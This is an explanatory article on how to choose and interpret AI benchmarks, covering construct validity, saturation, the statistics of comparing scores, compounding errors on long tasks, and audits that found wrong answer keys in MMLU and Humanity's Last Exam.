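# Choosing AI Benchmarks That Track the Capabilities That Matter

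## What a benchmark score stands for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is called an item. Developers run many benchmarks on their language models, which are systems that respond to written instructions with text and, more recently, with actions on a computer. Buyers, researchers and regulators take the resulting percentages as measures of what the models can do. The set of benchmarks someone chooses for judging a model is called an evaluation suite.

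A benchmark score is evidence about an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that the benchmark's makers want to measure. This ability is called a construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, measure abstract qualities indirectly, and that no definite metric exists for those qualities. Some scores are much better evidence about the construct than others.

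### From an ability to a number

GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, is simple enough that we can trace every step from the ability it tests to the score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released about 8,500 grade-school word problems, with about 1,000 of them kept for testing. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets (six). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

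*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K to illustrate the chain. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The scoring rule is exact match, so an answer is correct only if its final number equals the stored answer. The last link is the claim, which is whatever someone asserts about the model because of its score.

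Any of these links can fail. Word problems require reading comprehension as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure of either. Exact-match scoring ignores the working, and Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are wary of extending that to logical reasoning in general. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes an earlier example of such overextension, in which researchers came to treat GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, as a general marker of progress for their whole field.

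The score also depends on the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and effort limits the model is given. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because arithmetic slips were a common source of error. When they trained one model to write only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, ran a small open model on 100 GSM8K items. The model solved 58 with one attempt per item and 62 when its most common answer among four attempts was used, a difference well within chance. On 79 items, at least one of the four attempts was right. Using the model at 79% accuracy would require some way of picking out the right attempt, but 79 is the more informative figure for someone who wants to know what the model can do on a good try.

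A score can also reflect contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores over the years, because models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind.

### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the construct it is named for. The idea comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They were writing about traits such as anxiety, for which there is no direct measure to check a questionnaire against. They argued that a tester has to assemble evidence from many sources. Later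 writers have sorted that evidence into kinds, five of which matter here.

Face validity is whether a test looks like a test of the right thing. A driving exam in which the candidate drives a car has it. Having or lacking face validity is only weak evidence of whether a test measures the right thing. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a column of mercury looks nothing like hotness. The thermometer still proved a better instrument than the human skin that people first checked it against.

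Content validity is whether a test's items cover the whole construct. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park involves real driving but doesn't show how the candidate handles a motorway. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns against covering only the part that is easy to measure. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. Exams that forbid calculators use convenient numbers, so a benchmark built from their questions can't show whether a model copes with awkward numbers.

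Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance on something outside the test, such as paid work. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer asks job applicants to manipulate blocks only to predict how well they will work. The test works if the applicants who do well on it later turn out to be good workers, even if nobody can say what ability it measures. Checking this requires recording the test scores, measuring the later work separately, and comparing the two.

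Convergent validity is agreement between tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity is the lack of such agreement between tests of different things. Two French exams from different boards should put roughly the same pupils at the top. If pupils' marks on one of them matched their maths marks more closely than their marks on the other French exam, the school would have reason to question what that exam measured.

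AI benchmarks do rather badly on this last check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks were about as similar to rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks as to one another. The paper also used item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together on one scale. It tested whether two separate abilities would predict a model's answers on a pair of benchmarks better than a single shared one. When a knowledge benchmark was paired with a reasoning benchmark, the second ability improved the predictions by 0.011, on a measure where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect prediction earns 1. The improvement was 0.062 when a benchmark of refusing harmful requests was paired with one of wrongly refusing harmless requests, where a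 high score on one tends to go with a low score on the other.

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

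Desai and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that a model with a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is better at reasoning specifically. It does not show that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability. Separate abilities can rise together when something else drives both, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. The 53 models ranged from very small to very large, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate out a general ability that may raise every score at once.

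### How one test replaces another

Even a valid benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest score a faultless model could get. That ceiling can lie below 100% because some items have wrong or missing answers; Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of the problems in GSM8K are broken. When headroom runs out, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces an index of saturation, requires both conditions. If the top models cluster at a low score, they have stagnated, but the benchmark is not saturated, because a new kind of model may still score higher.

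This cycle has repeated several times, and the older scores below are historical. GLUE appeared in 2018. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, against an estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder replacement, on which models roughly matched people in about a year. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) then introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, against an estimated 89.8% for experts, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 91.8%. GPQA was harder still, with science questions on which skilled non-experts scored 34% even with free use of the web. GPT-4 scored 39% on its 198-question Diamond subset when the benchmark came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form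 Hallucination Detection* (2026). For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand specialists, discarding those that existing models could answer. Models scored between 2.7% and 13.4% at launch, and the best score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page in August 2026 was 55.5%. Meanwhile attention moved to agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions towards a goal. On SWE-bench Verified, where the goal is to repair a real fault in a software project, the best score rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026, according to Kaliaperumal. Newer tests are also nearing their maximum scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

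Every replacement interrupts the record of scores, because results on the new test can't be compared directly with results on the old one. So evaluators also try to get more out of the tests they already have. Some score models on a hard subset, the items left after removing those that most strong models solve. GPQA Diamond is also a subset, but it was selected by human rather than model results, keeping questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. Other evaluators combine scores from several benchmarks into a single number, called a composite index. SuperGLUE's overall score was an early example, and Wang and colleagues weighted every task equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. Others change the unit of measurement. A model's time horizon, for example, is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes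 a skilled person.

### Two opposite errors

A benchmark suite can fail by missing gains that occurred, or by showing gains that do not carry over to anything else. The evidence on saturation, difficulty, statistical scales and real work all concerns how to choose benchmarks that avoid both failures.

MMLU has missed gains at both ends of its scale. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The three smaller versions scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, close to the 25% that guessing earns on four-option questions, although the largest of the three was almost five times the size of the smallest. Scores on easier benchmarks rose fairly steadily with size, but MMLU scores showed no clear improvement until the fourth and largest version, which scored 43.9%. Kaliaperumal notes that four years later, four strong models were within four points of one another at the top of the scale.

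The opposite failure, a score that rises more than the capability it stands for, is harder to spot because people welcome a higher score. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, up from a previous record of 7.8%. On Witness, a separate puzzle benchmark, the same model was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had come near its ARC-AGI-3 score. Kaliaperumal finds this consistent with training on similar puzzles. A single comparison can't establish that, and part of the gain may well be general. A real gain can also be narrower than people claim. Phan and colleagues warned at the outset that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not alone suggest that a model could do research independently.

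Which error is worse depends on what the suite is for. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of the inferences people draw from a score. On that view, the same benchmark can be valid for one purpose and useless for another.

A buyer comparing products wants test items that resemble the intended work, run in the setup the product will use. Kaliaperumal compares OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, a flagship model eleven weeks older. Luna wins on seven of ten benchmarks of agentic and professional work, but on a test of recall from long documents it scores 41.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.5%. A firm that searches long contracts should focus on the recall scores and give little weight to an average. Saturation need not be a problem for a buyer either. If two models both score near the ceiling on a valid test of the job, both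 can do it, and the buyer can choose on price.

A benchmark suite can't track progress once models saturate it. It needs items easy enough to separate weak models, items hard enough to separate strong ones, and a setup that keeps scores comparable from year to year.

Deciding whether a model needs safeguards requires an estimate of the most it can do. A developer worried that a model could help someone break into computer networks needs to know what it can do for a determined user with good tools and many attempts, which is closer to Kaliaperumal's 79 than to his 58. Underestimating that ability may mean releasing a dangerous model without protection, while overestimating it means unnecessary restrictions. The first error is worse, which is a reason to give the model good tools and many attempts in testing. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions against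 basing such decisions on benchmark results alone. The survey also notes that a benchmark too narrow to justify a broad label can still help detect whether a change made a difference. GSM8K has plenty of room to show such differences in Kaliaperumal's small model, which missed 42% of items at the first attempt.

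## How averages and ceilings hide gains: the arithmetic

Even a benchmark with plenty of headroom can hide a large gain, because its score is an average over easy and hard items. Suppose a test has 900 easy items and 100 hard ones. Model A solves 97% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones, for 883 right answers and a score of 88.3%. A newer model, B, solves 95% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, for 895 right answers and a score of 89.5%. B solves four times as many hard items as A, but its score is only 1.2 points higher.

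The weights explain this. The hard items make up a tenth of the test, so a gain of 30 points on them adds 3 points to the average. B also loses 2 points on the easy items, which make up the other nine tenths, and that lowers the average by 1.8.

Gains and losses on individual tasks can cancel in real results too. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a model before and after extra training on 104 banking-support tasks, running each task many times. The average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the model improved on 69 tasks and got worse on 28. Of those 97 changes, 46 were too large to attribute to chance.

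### Standard errors and paired comparison

B's overall gain of 1.2 points could be luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one such draw and the score on the whole pool. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n items, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is about 1.0 point for each model here. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 1.4 points. B's gain is therefore smaller than one standard error, and by convention a difference should reach about two before anyone treats it as real.

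On the 100 hard items alone, the standard errors are larger because there are fewer items. They are 3.0 points for A, 4.9 for B and 5.7 for the difference. But the gain is 30 points, or 5.2 standard errors, so the improvement shows up much more clearly on the smaller test.

This calculation ignores that both models answered the same items. If the draw happened to include many difficult items, both scores were lower, and subtracting one from the other removes that effect. A paired comparison uses this by giving each item +1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A did and 0 if the models did equally well, then calculating the standard error of the average. Items on which the models agree add almost nothing to the noise. The result depends on how often the models disagree, and the table assumes plausible rates of disagreement.

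| Items | Only A right | Only B right | B's gain (points) | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 25 | 7 | −2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 hard | 2 | 32 | +30.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| All 1,000 | 27 | 39 | +1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Pairing cuts the overall standard error from 1.4 points to 0.8. An unpaired comparison would need three times as many items to match that precision. Pairing also makes B's loss on the easy items clearer, at 3.2 standard errors. But the overall gain is still only 1.5 standard errors, and it would reach only 1.7 even if the models agreed on as many items as their totals allow. The overall score combines a gain and a loss that offset each other, and only splitting the items by difficulty reveals both.

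The split between easy and hard items is fair only if the evaluator fixes it before looking at the results. Suppose model A has an even chance of solving each of 200 items and happens to fail 100 of them. If someone labels those 100 as hard and runs A again, it will solve about 50, so its score on the "hard" items will rise from 0% to about 50% even though the model hasn't changed.

How much pairing helps depends on how alike the models are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For A and B that would be 1.0 point. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers also helps, since a model may answer differently on each try. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired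 comparison can distinguish two models near 50% only if they differ by about 11 points. Wang puts the figure at 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

Published error bars are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. One cause is counting repeated answers to the same item as if they were new items. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3. Treating related questions as independent has the same effect. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

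More attempts reduce uncertainty about the particular items on the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which covers only those items, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of that kind. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, a summary of the work by NIST, the US standards institute. Anyone measuring mathematical ability rather than performance on 500 particular problems needs the wider error bar of generalized accuracy.

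Hard subsets are usually small, and small tests need extra care. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 100-item tests and found that intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula available in standard software. A gain of five standard errors remains clear after this correction, but a gain of two might not.

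### Ceilings, and three ways to report a gain

Even if all items were equally hard, equal improvements in ability would raise the score by unequal amounts. A common way to describe test scores is the S-shaped logistic curve, score = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the items. The table shows how the score changes as a model's ability rises one unit at a time.

| Ability (x) | Score | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
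|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 56% | 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 60% | 1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 62% | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 63% | 1 |

The last step is as large as the first but adds only a twentieth as many points. It is also harder to detect. On a 1,000-item test, the first step is 11 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, and the last is 2.3. Reporting the gain in other units makes the last step look bigger but doesn't restore the lost precision, because the comparison depends on 18 wrong answers against 7.

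Raw points give every item the same value, whichever model solves it. That is reasonable for a firm that gives a model 1,000 invoices and saves the same amount on each one processed correctly, and for that firm progress really has slowed.

Error rates are useful when failures matter most. If a person has to find and fix each error, raising accuracy from 98.2% to 99.3% removes about 61% of that person's work. Error rates are misleading at the bottom of the scale, where a model that goes from 1% to 2% doubles its successes but removes only about 1% of its errors.

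Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each extra unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. They treat both ends of the scale alike, so going from 1% to 2% and going from 98% to 99% both count as a gain of 0.7. Using them requires a stronger assumption, that scores follow a logistic curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the steps are equal only because of the choice of curve. Other curves fit benchmark results about as well and would space the same models differently. He also doubts that any one scale suits every use. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even if it seldom succeeds.

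Lewis's objection applies to claims about the size of a gain, and much less to claims that a gain occurred. The flattening at the ends doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. The research group Epoch AI, which fits a logistic curve to each of many benchmarks, warns that a wide range of abilities produces similar scores near 0% and 100%.

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and near those limits they exaggerate chance differences. On a test of 1,000 items, rising from 998 correct answers to 999 counts for as much as rising from 50% to 67%. Log-odds also don't undo the effect of averaging. B's overall gain over A is 0.12 in log-odds, which hides a gain of 1.8 on the hard items and a loss of 0.5 on the easy ones.

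### Wrong answer keys

The calculations so far assume that the highest possible score is 100%. Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower that ceiling, and audits have found enough of them to matter. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%.

If a model's score rises from 90% to 93%, its errors measured against 100% fall from 10 points to 7, a reduction of 30%. But 6 points in each total are not the model's errors. Excluding those, its errors fall from 4 points to 1, a reduction of 75%. In log-odds, the gain is 0.4 before this correction and 1.4 after it.

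The correction depends on the estimated rate of wrong keys. If 5% of keys are wrong, the same rise from 90% to 93% removes 60% of the real errors. If 7% are wrong, it removes all of them. Auditors who find 12 wrong keys in 200 items would estimate a rate of 6%, with a Wilson interval from about 3.5% to 10%. At 3.5%, the rise removes less than half of the real errors, and at 10% a score of 93% should not occur. A small audit can therefore show that the ceiling is below 100% without showing how close a model is to it. Measuring that distance requires checking every item, deleting or repairing the bad ones, and rescoring the old and new models on what is left.

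A score above the supposed ceiling means that either the audit was wrong or the model gave some of the wrong answers stored in the answer key. The model may have done so because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or because it saw the key in training.

Wrong answer keys also collect in hard subsets. If a test of 1,000 items has 60 wrong keys and 40 items that are beyond today's models, an evaluator who keeps only the items that every strong model fails will end up with about 100 items, 60 of them with wrong keys. A faultless model would score 40% on this subset. Checking keys therefore matters most on the items that look most useful for separating strong models. Auditors can use statistical estimates of item difficulty, such as those of Keller and colleagues, to decide which items to check first.

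### Long tasks

A small improvement on short questions can greatly raise the success rate on long jobs. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A benchmark that tests single steps would show a gain of only 4 percentage points, even though the completion rate for the whole job more than doubled.

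*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) expresses this as the length of job that a model can finish. With per-step reliability p, a model completes half of all jobs that are ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps long. That is about 14 steps at 95% reliability and 69 at 99%. The paper argues that compounding errors, which people often cite as a reason to doubt that models can do long jobs, also mean that small gains greatly lengthen the feasible job once reliability is high. Short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when its practical effects are growing.

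The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that one error ruins the job. Neither assumption holds exactly, and the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

Models can repair mistakes. If a model that is 95% reliable per step notices and fixes half of its errors, its effective reliability per step rises to 97.5%, and it completes 60% of the 20-step jobs instead of 36%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer models adapt to their mistakes far better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that had failed.

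Jobs also differ in difficulty. Suppose per-step reliability is 90% on half of the jobs and 100% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the model completes 12% of the first half and all of the second, or 56% overall. Multiplying the average reliability across steps gives the wrong answer because failures are concentrated in the difficult jobs.

Length itself can make the steps harder, which pushes completion below the prediction. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs (87%). When the same chain continued to step 48, the model got the first 24 steps right in only 573 runs (72%). Squaring 87% would predict that at least 76% of runs complete the long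 chain, but only 72% were still correct halfway through. In a follow-up experiment, Zhao traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that it did worse on later turns, although models that reason at length before answering were not affected. These further errors change the score only when the model can recover from a mistake or earn partial credit, because otherwise the first error already fails the task.

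These complications limit how far anyone can extrapolate from medium to very high reliability. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the longest task it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. The measured ratio was between a quarter and a sixth. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord replaced the constant rate with one that falls during a task.

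Zhao shows that curves of success against length can't settle the question, as the two kinds of job above illustrate. The model completes 56% of 20-step jobs and 51% of 40-step ones. Its failure rate is constant within each job, but the small drop makes it look as though a model that survives the first 20 steps becomes very reliable. Nearly all the 40-step jobs it completes are from the easy half.

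### Floors

The same multiplication hides progress at the bottom of the scale. If per-step reliability on a 20-step job rises from 50% in an older model to 80% in a newer one, the completion rate rises from about one in a million to 1.2%. On a test of 100 such jobs, the older model will almost certainly score zero, and the newer one has a 31% chance of scoring zero too.

Partial credit shows the difference. If the grader checks every step separately, the older model scores 50% and the newer one 80%. If it counts only the steps completed before the first failure, the older model averages 1 step out of 20 and the newer one 4. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses a weighted share of completed subtasks because under pass-or-fail grading, an agent that completes 8 of 10 subtasks and one that completes 1 of 10 both score zero.

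An agent's score depends heavily on how strictly a benchmark gives partial credit. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) presents a benchmark for web agents in which each task has several checkpoints, each made up of several steps. One measure counts only the checkpoints with every step correct, while a looser one averages the share of correct steps in each checkpoint. An agent that gets four out of five steps right at every checkpoint scores 0% on the stricter measure and 80% on the looser one.

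Giving partial credit assumes that progress on the parts is progress towards the whole. That fails if an agent completes the routine steps and misses the one that contains all the difficulty. It is safer to publish both the full-pass rate and the partial-credit score, as *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, does. On its multi-turn tasks, Claude Opus had the highest full-pass rate with either of two AI judges. On partial credit, one judge put Opus first and the other put Gemini ahead by 0.005, a difference well within the noise.

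The other way to detect gains when scores are near zero is to give the model repeated attempts at each item. If a model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which evaluators call pass@k. Suppose p rises from 0.1% to 1% on every item of a 100-item test. With one attempt per item, the expected number solved rises from 0.1 to 1, which is too small a change to notice. With 100 attempts per item, it rises from about 10 to 63.

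In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers until one or two were correct, up to about 100,000 tries, and estimated the success rate p as successes divided by tries. Small models that would have scored zero had success rates around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. The finding bears on a wider dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly.

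The method needs items that a model can't guess. On four-option questions, a model guessing at random has a 94% chance of answering correctly at least once in ten tries. Allowing many attempts can also create a new ceiling. The extra training that Milletarì and Kundu studied clearly raised single-attempt success, but the difference was no longer clear with five attempts per task and had almost vanished with twenty. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. To measure consistency directly, evaluators use the probability that all k attempts succeed, pᵏ. A model with p = 90% succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

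A score of zero needs an error bar as much as any other. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual formula gives it a standard error of exactly zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A model with a true success rate of 3% has a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 failures rule out only success rates above about 3%.

In safety testing, an agent's failure to complete a dangerous task can fall far short of showing that it is unable to. Developers sometimes divide such a task into milestones and start the agent at each one separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails ten times at each of four milestones, and calculates how many attempts it could make in the real world before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%. The answer is 169 attempts if every failure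 sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps the progress it has made. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in the real world than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test can't check.

On very hard tests, a single success can be strong evidence of capability. Wang observes that nobody objects to a sample size of one when a model solves an important open problem, because the chance of solving it by luck was close to zero. But once several models have had some successes, comparing them requires the same statistics as any other test.

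### What to report

Most of these corrections require the result on every item, so the most useful thing an evaluator can publish is a file showing which items each model got right on each attempt. With this file, readers can make paired comparisons with later models and drop items whose answer keys prove wrong, which they can't do with a table of percentages.

A summary should give the score for each difficulty band next to the overall average, with bands fixed in advance and a paired standard error for each difference. For A and B, the main result is that B scored 30 points higher than A on hard items and 2 points lower on easy ones.

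Near the ceiling, the number of wrong answers is more informative than the percentage. Reporting "18 errors, down to 7" shows both how large the improvement is and how little evidence supports it. The evaluator should also report how many items have had their answer keys checked. Log-odds are useful for comparing gains at different points on the scale, provided that the evaluator first removes the bad items and states that the spacing depends on the assumed curve.

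For long tasks, evaluators should measure completion at several lengths instead of estimating it from single-step success rates. When a model fails every attempt, they should report the number of attempts and the highest success rate consistent with those failures, such as "0 of 100, so probably below 3%" instead of "0%". If they give partial credit, they should also publish the full-pass rate.

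## Reviews of benchmark design and audits of test questions

Careful statistics can't repair a benchmark whose items test the wrong ability or whose answer key contains errors. Some researchers look for these faults by reading the papers that introduce benchmarks and recording how the makers defined, sampled and scored the ability. Others check a single benchmark item by item.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

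Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these for relevance and kept 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what the paper claimed.

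Most of the papers (78.2%) define the ability they measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. People understand "harmlessness", for example, in many ways. So only about 41% of the papers give a definition that specialists broadly share. Just over half the papers (53.4%) offer evidence that the benchmark measures what it is named for. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others must judge for themselves whether a gap between two models could be chance.

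Benchmark makers often choose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, they took all their items from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose questions often serve as a benchmark. Contestants can't use calculators, so a question might end in 12 × 15, even though the same reasoning could lead to 48,317 × 2,906. A model's AIME score doesn't predict how it would do on questions with larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues note language models struggle with. AIME questions are therefore suitable for testing whether a model finds the right method, but not whether it would get an engineer's calculations right without a calculator.

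The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and score any parts separately. The items should test that ability and little else. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 21.1% require a strict output format, and a model that reasons well can lose marks on those for a misplaced bracket. Testing the format separately, or allowing retries, separates the two skills. Makers should also draw their items systematically from a described pool and explain what they changed whenever they reuse an old dataset. They should check for contamination and keep some items unpublished, report sample sizes and uncertainty, study the mistakes that models make, and publish their reasons for thinking the tasks measure the ability.

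Studying a model's mistakes is an easy way to find out what a test measures. If most failures on a reasoning benchmark come from misread instructions, the benchmark largely tests how well models read instructions. GSM8K's creators published no such analysis for their set of grade-school word problems. Bean and colleagues also suggest letting models answer GSM8K with an arithmetic expression, which the scoring program would then evaluate. Calculation errors would no longer count as reasoning failures, and models wouldn't need a calculator, which only some test setups provide.

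These figures describe what papers report, which is only a rough guide to benchmark quality, because a paper may omit error bars for a sound test or carefully document a test that has a faulty answer key. Bean and colleagues also did not test whether benchmarks that follow their advice are better at predicting performance elsewhere. Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 papers and disagreed fairly often. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, which on a yes-or-no question corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The 47.8% figure is probably less reliable than the 16.0% figure, because deciding whether a definition is "contested" takes more judgement than checking whether a paper reports a standard error.

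The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it misses Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in 2025, and benchmarks that companies release on their own websites, including several that now appear in most announcements of new models. *BetterBench* (2024), an earlier assessment of 24 benchmarks, examined aspects of quality that benchmark developers control. Neither study set out to check thousands of individual answers, where the most damaging faults have turned up.

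### Wrong answers in knowledge and mathematics tests

MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was the standard measure of knowledge for years before anyone checked it systematically. Gema and colleagues did so in 2024 with MMLU-Redux, which Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes as an in-depth quality audit. They checked 100 questions in each subject by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. More than half of the virology questions they checked had errors. At that overall error rate, the 91.8% that OpenAI's o1 had reached by the end of 2024 was already close to the best score a faultless model could get.

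MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, was checked more thoroughly from the start. Wolfe reports that human reviewers first looked for bad questions, wrong answers and correct options marked as wrong. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged remaining problems for a second round of human review.

Humanity's Last Exam was especially prone to wrong answer keys because its creators discarded questions that existing models could answer. Like selecting a hard subset, this filter removes sound questions but keeps nearly all those with wrong keys.

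*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors when it ran its agent on the exam's biology and chemistry questions. Using human review and AI analysis, FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading in light of published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. In response to its findings, FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

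The exam's makers then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with the answer key about 18% of the time. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes them as saying that this is normal for expert-level tests and that physicians often disagree about complex cases. The rate also depends on how many reviewers must dissent before a question is flagged, since more questions will fail if one is enough than if several must agree.

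The 29% and 18% figures may therefore differ partly because some answers are disputed rather than wrong. This distinction matters less for scoring than it seems, because when experts disagree, even a faultless model can't know which answer the key gives. Neither figure describes the whole exam, since both audits concentrated on the life sciences and chemistry, and questions in pure mathematics leave less room for dispute.

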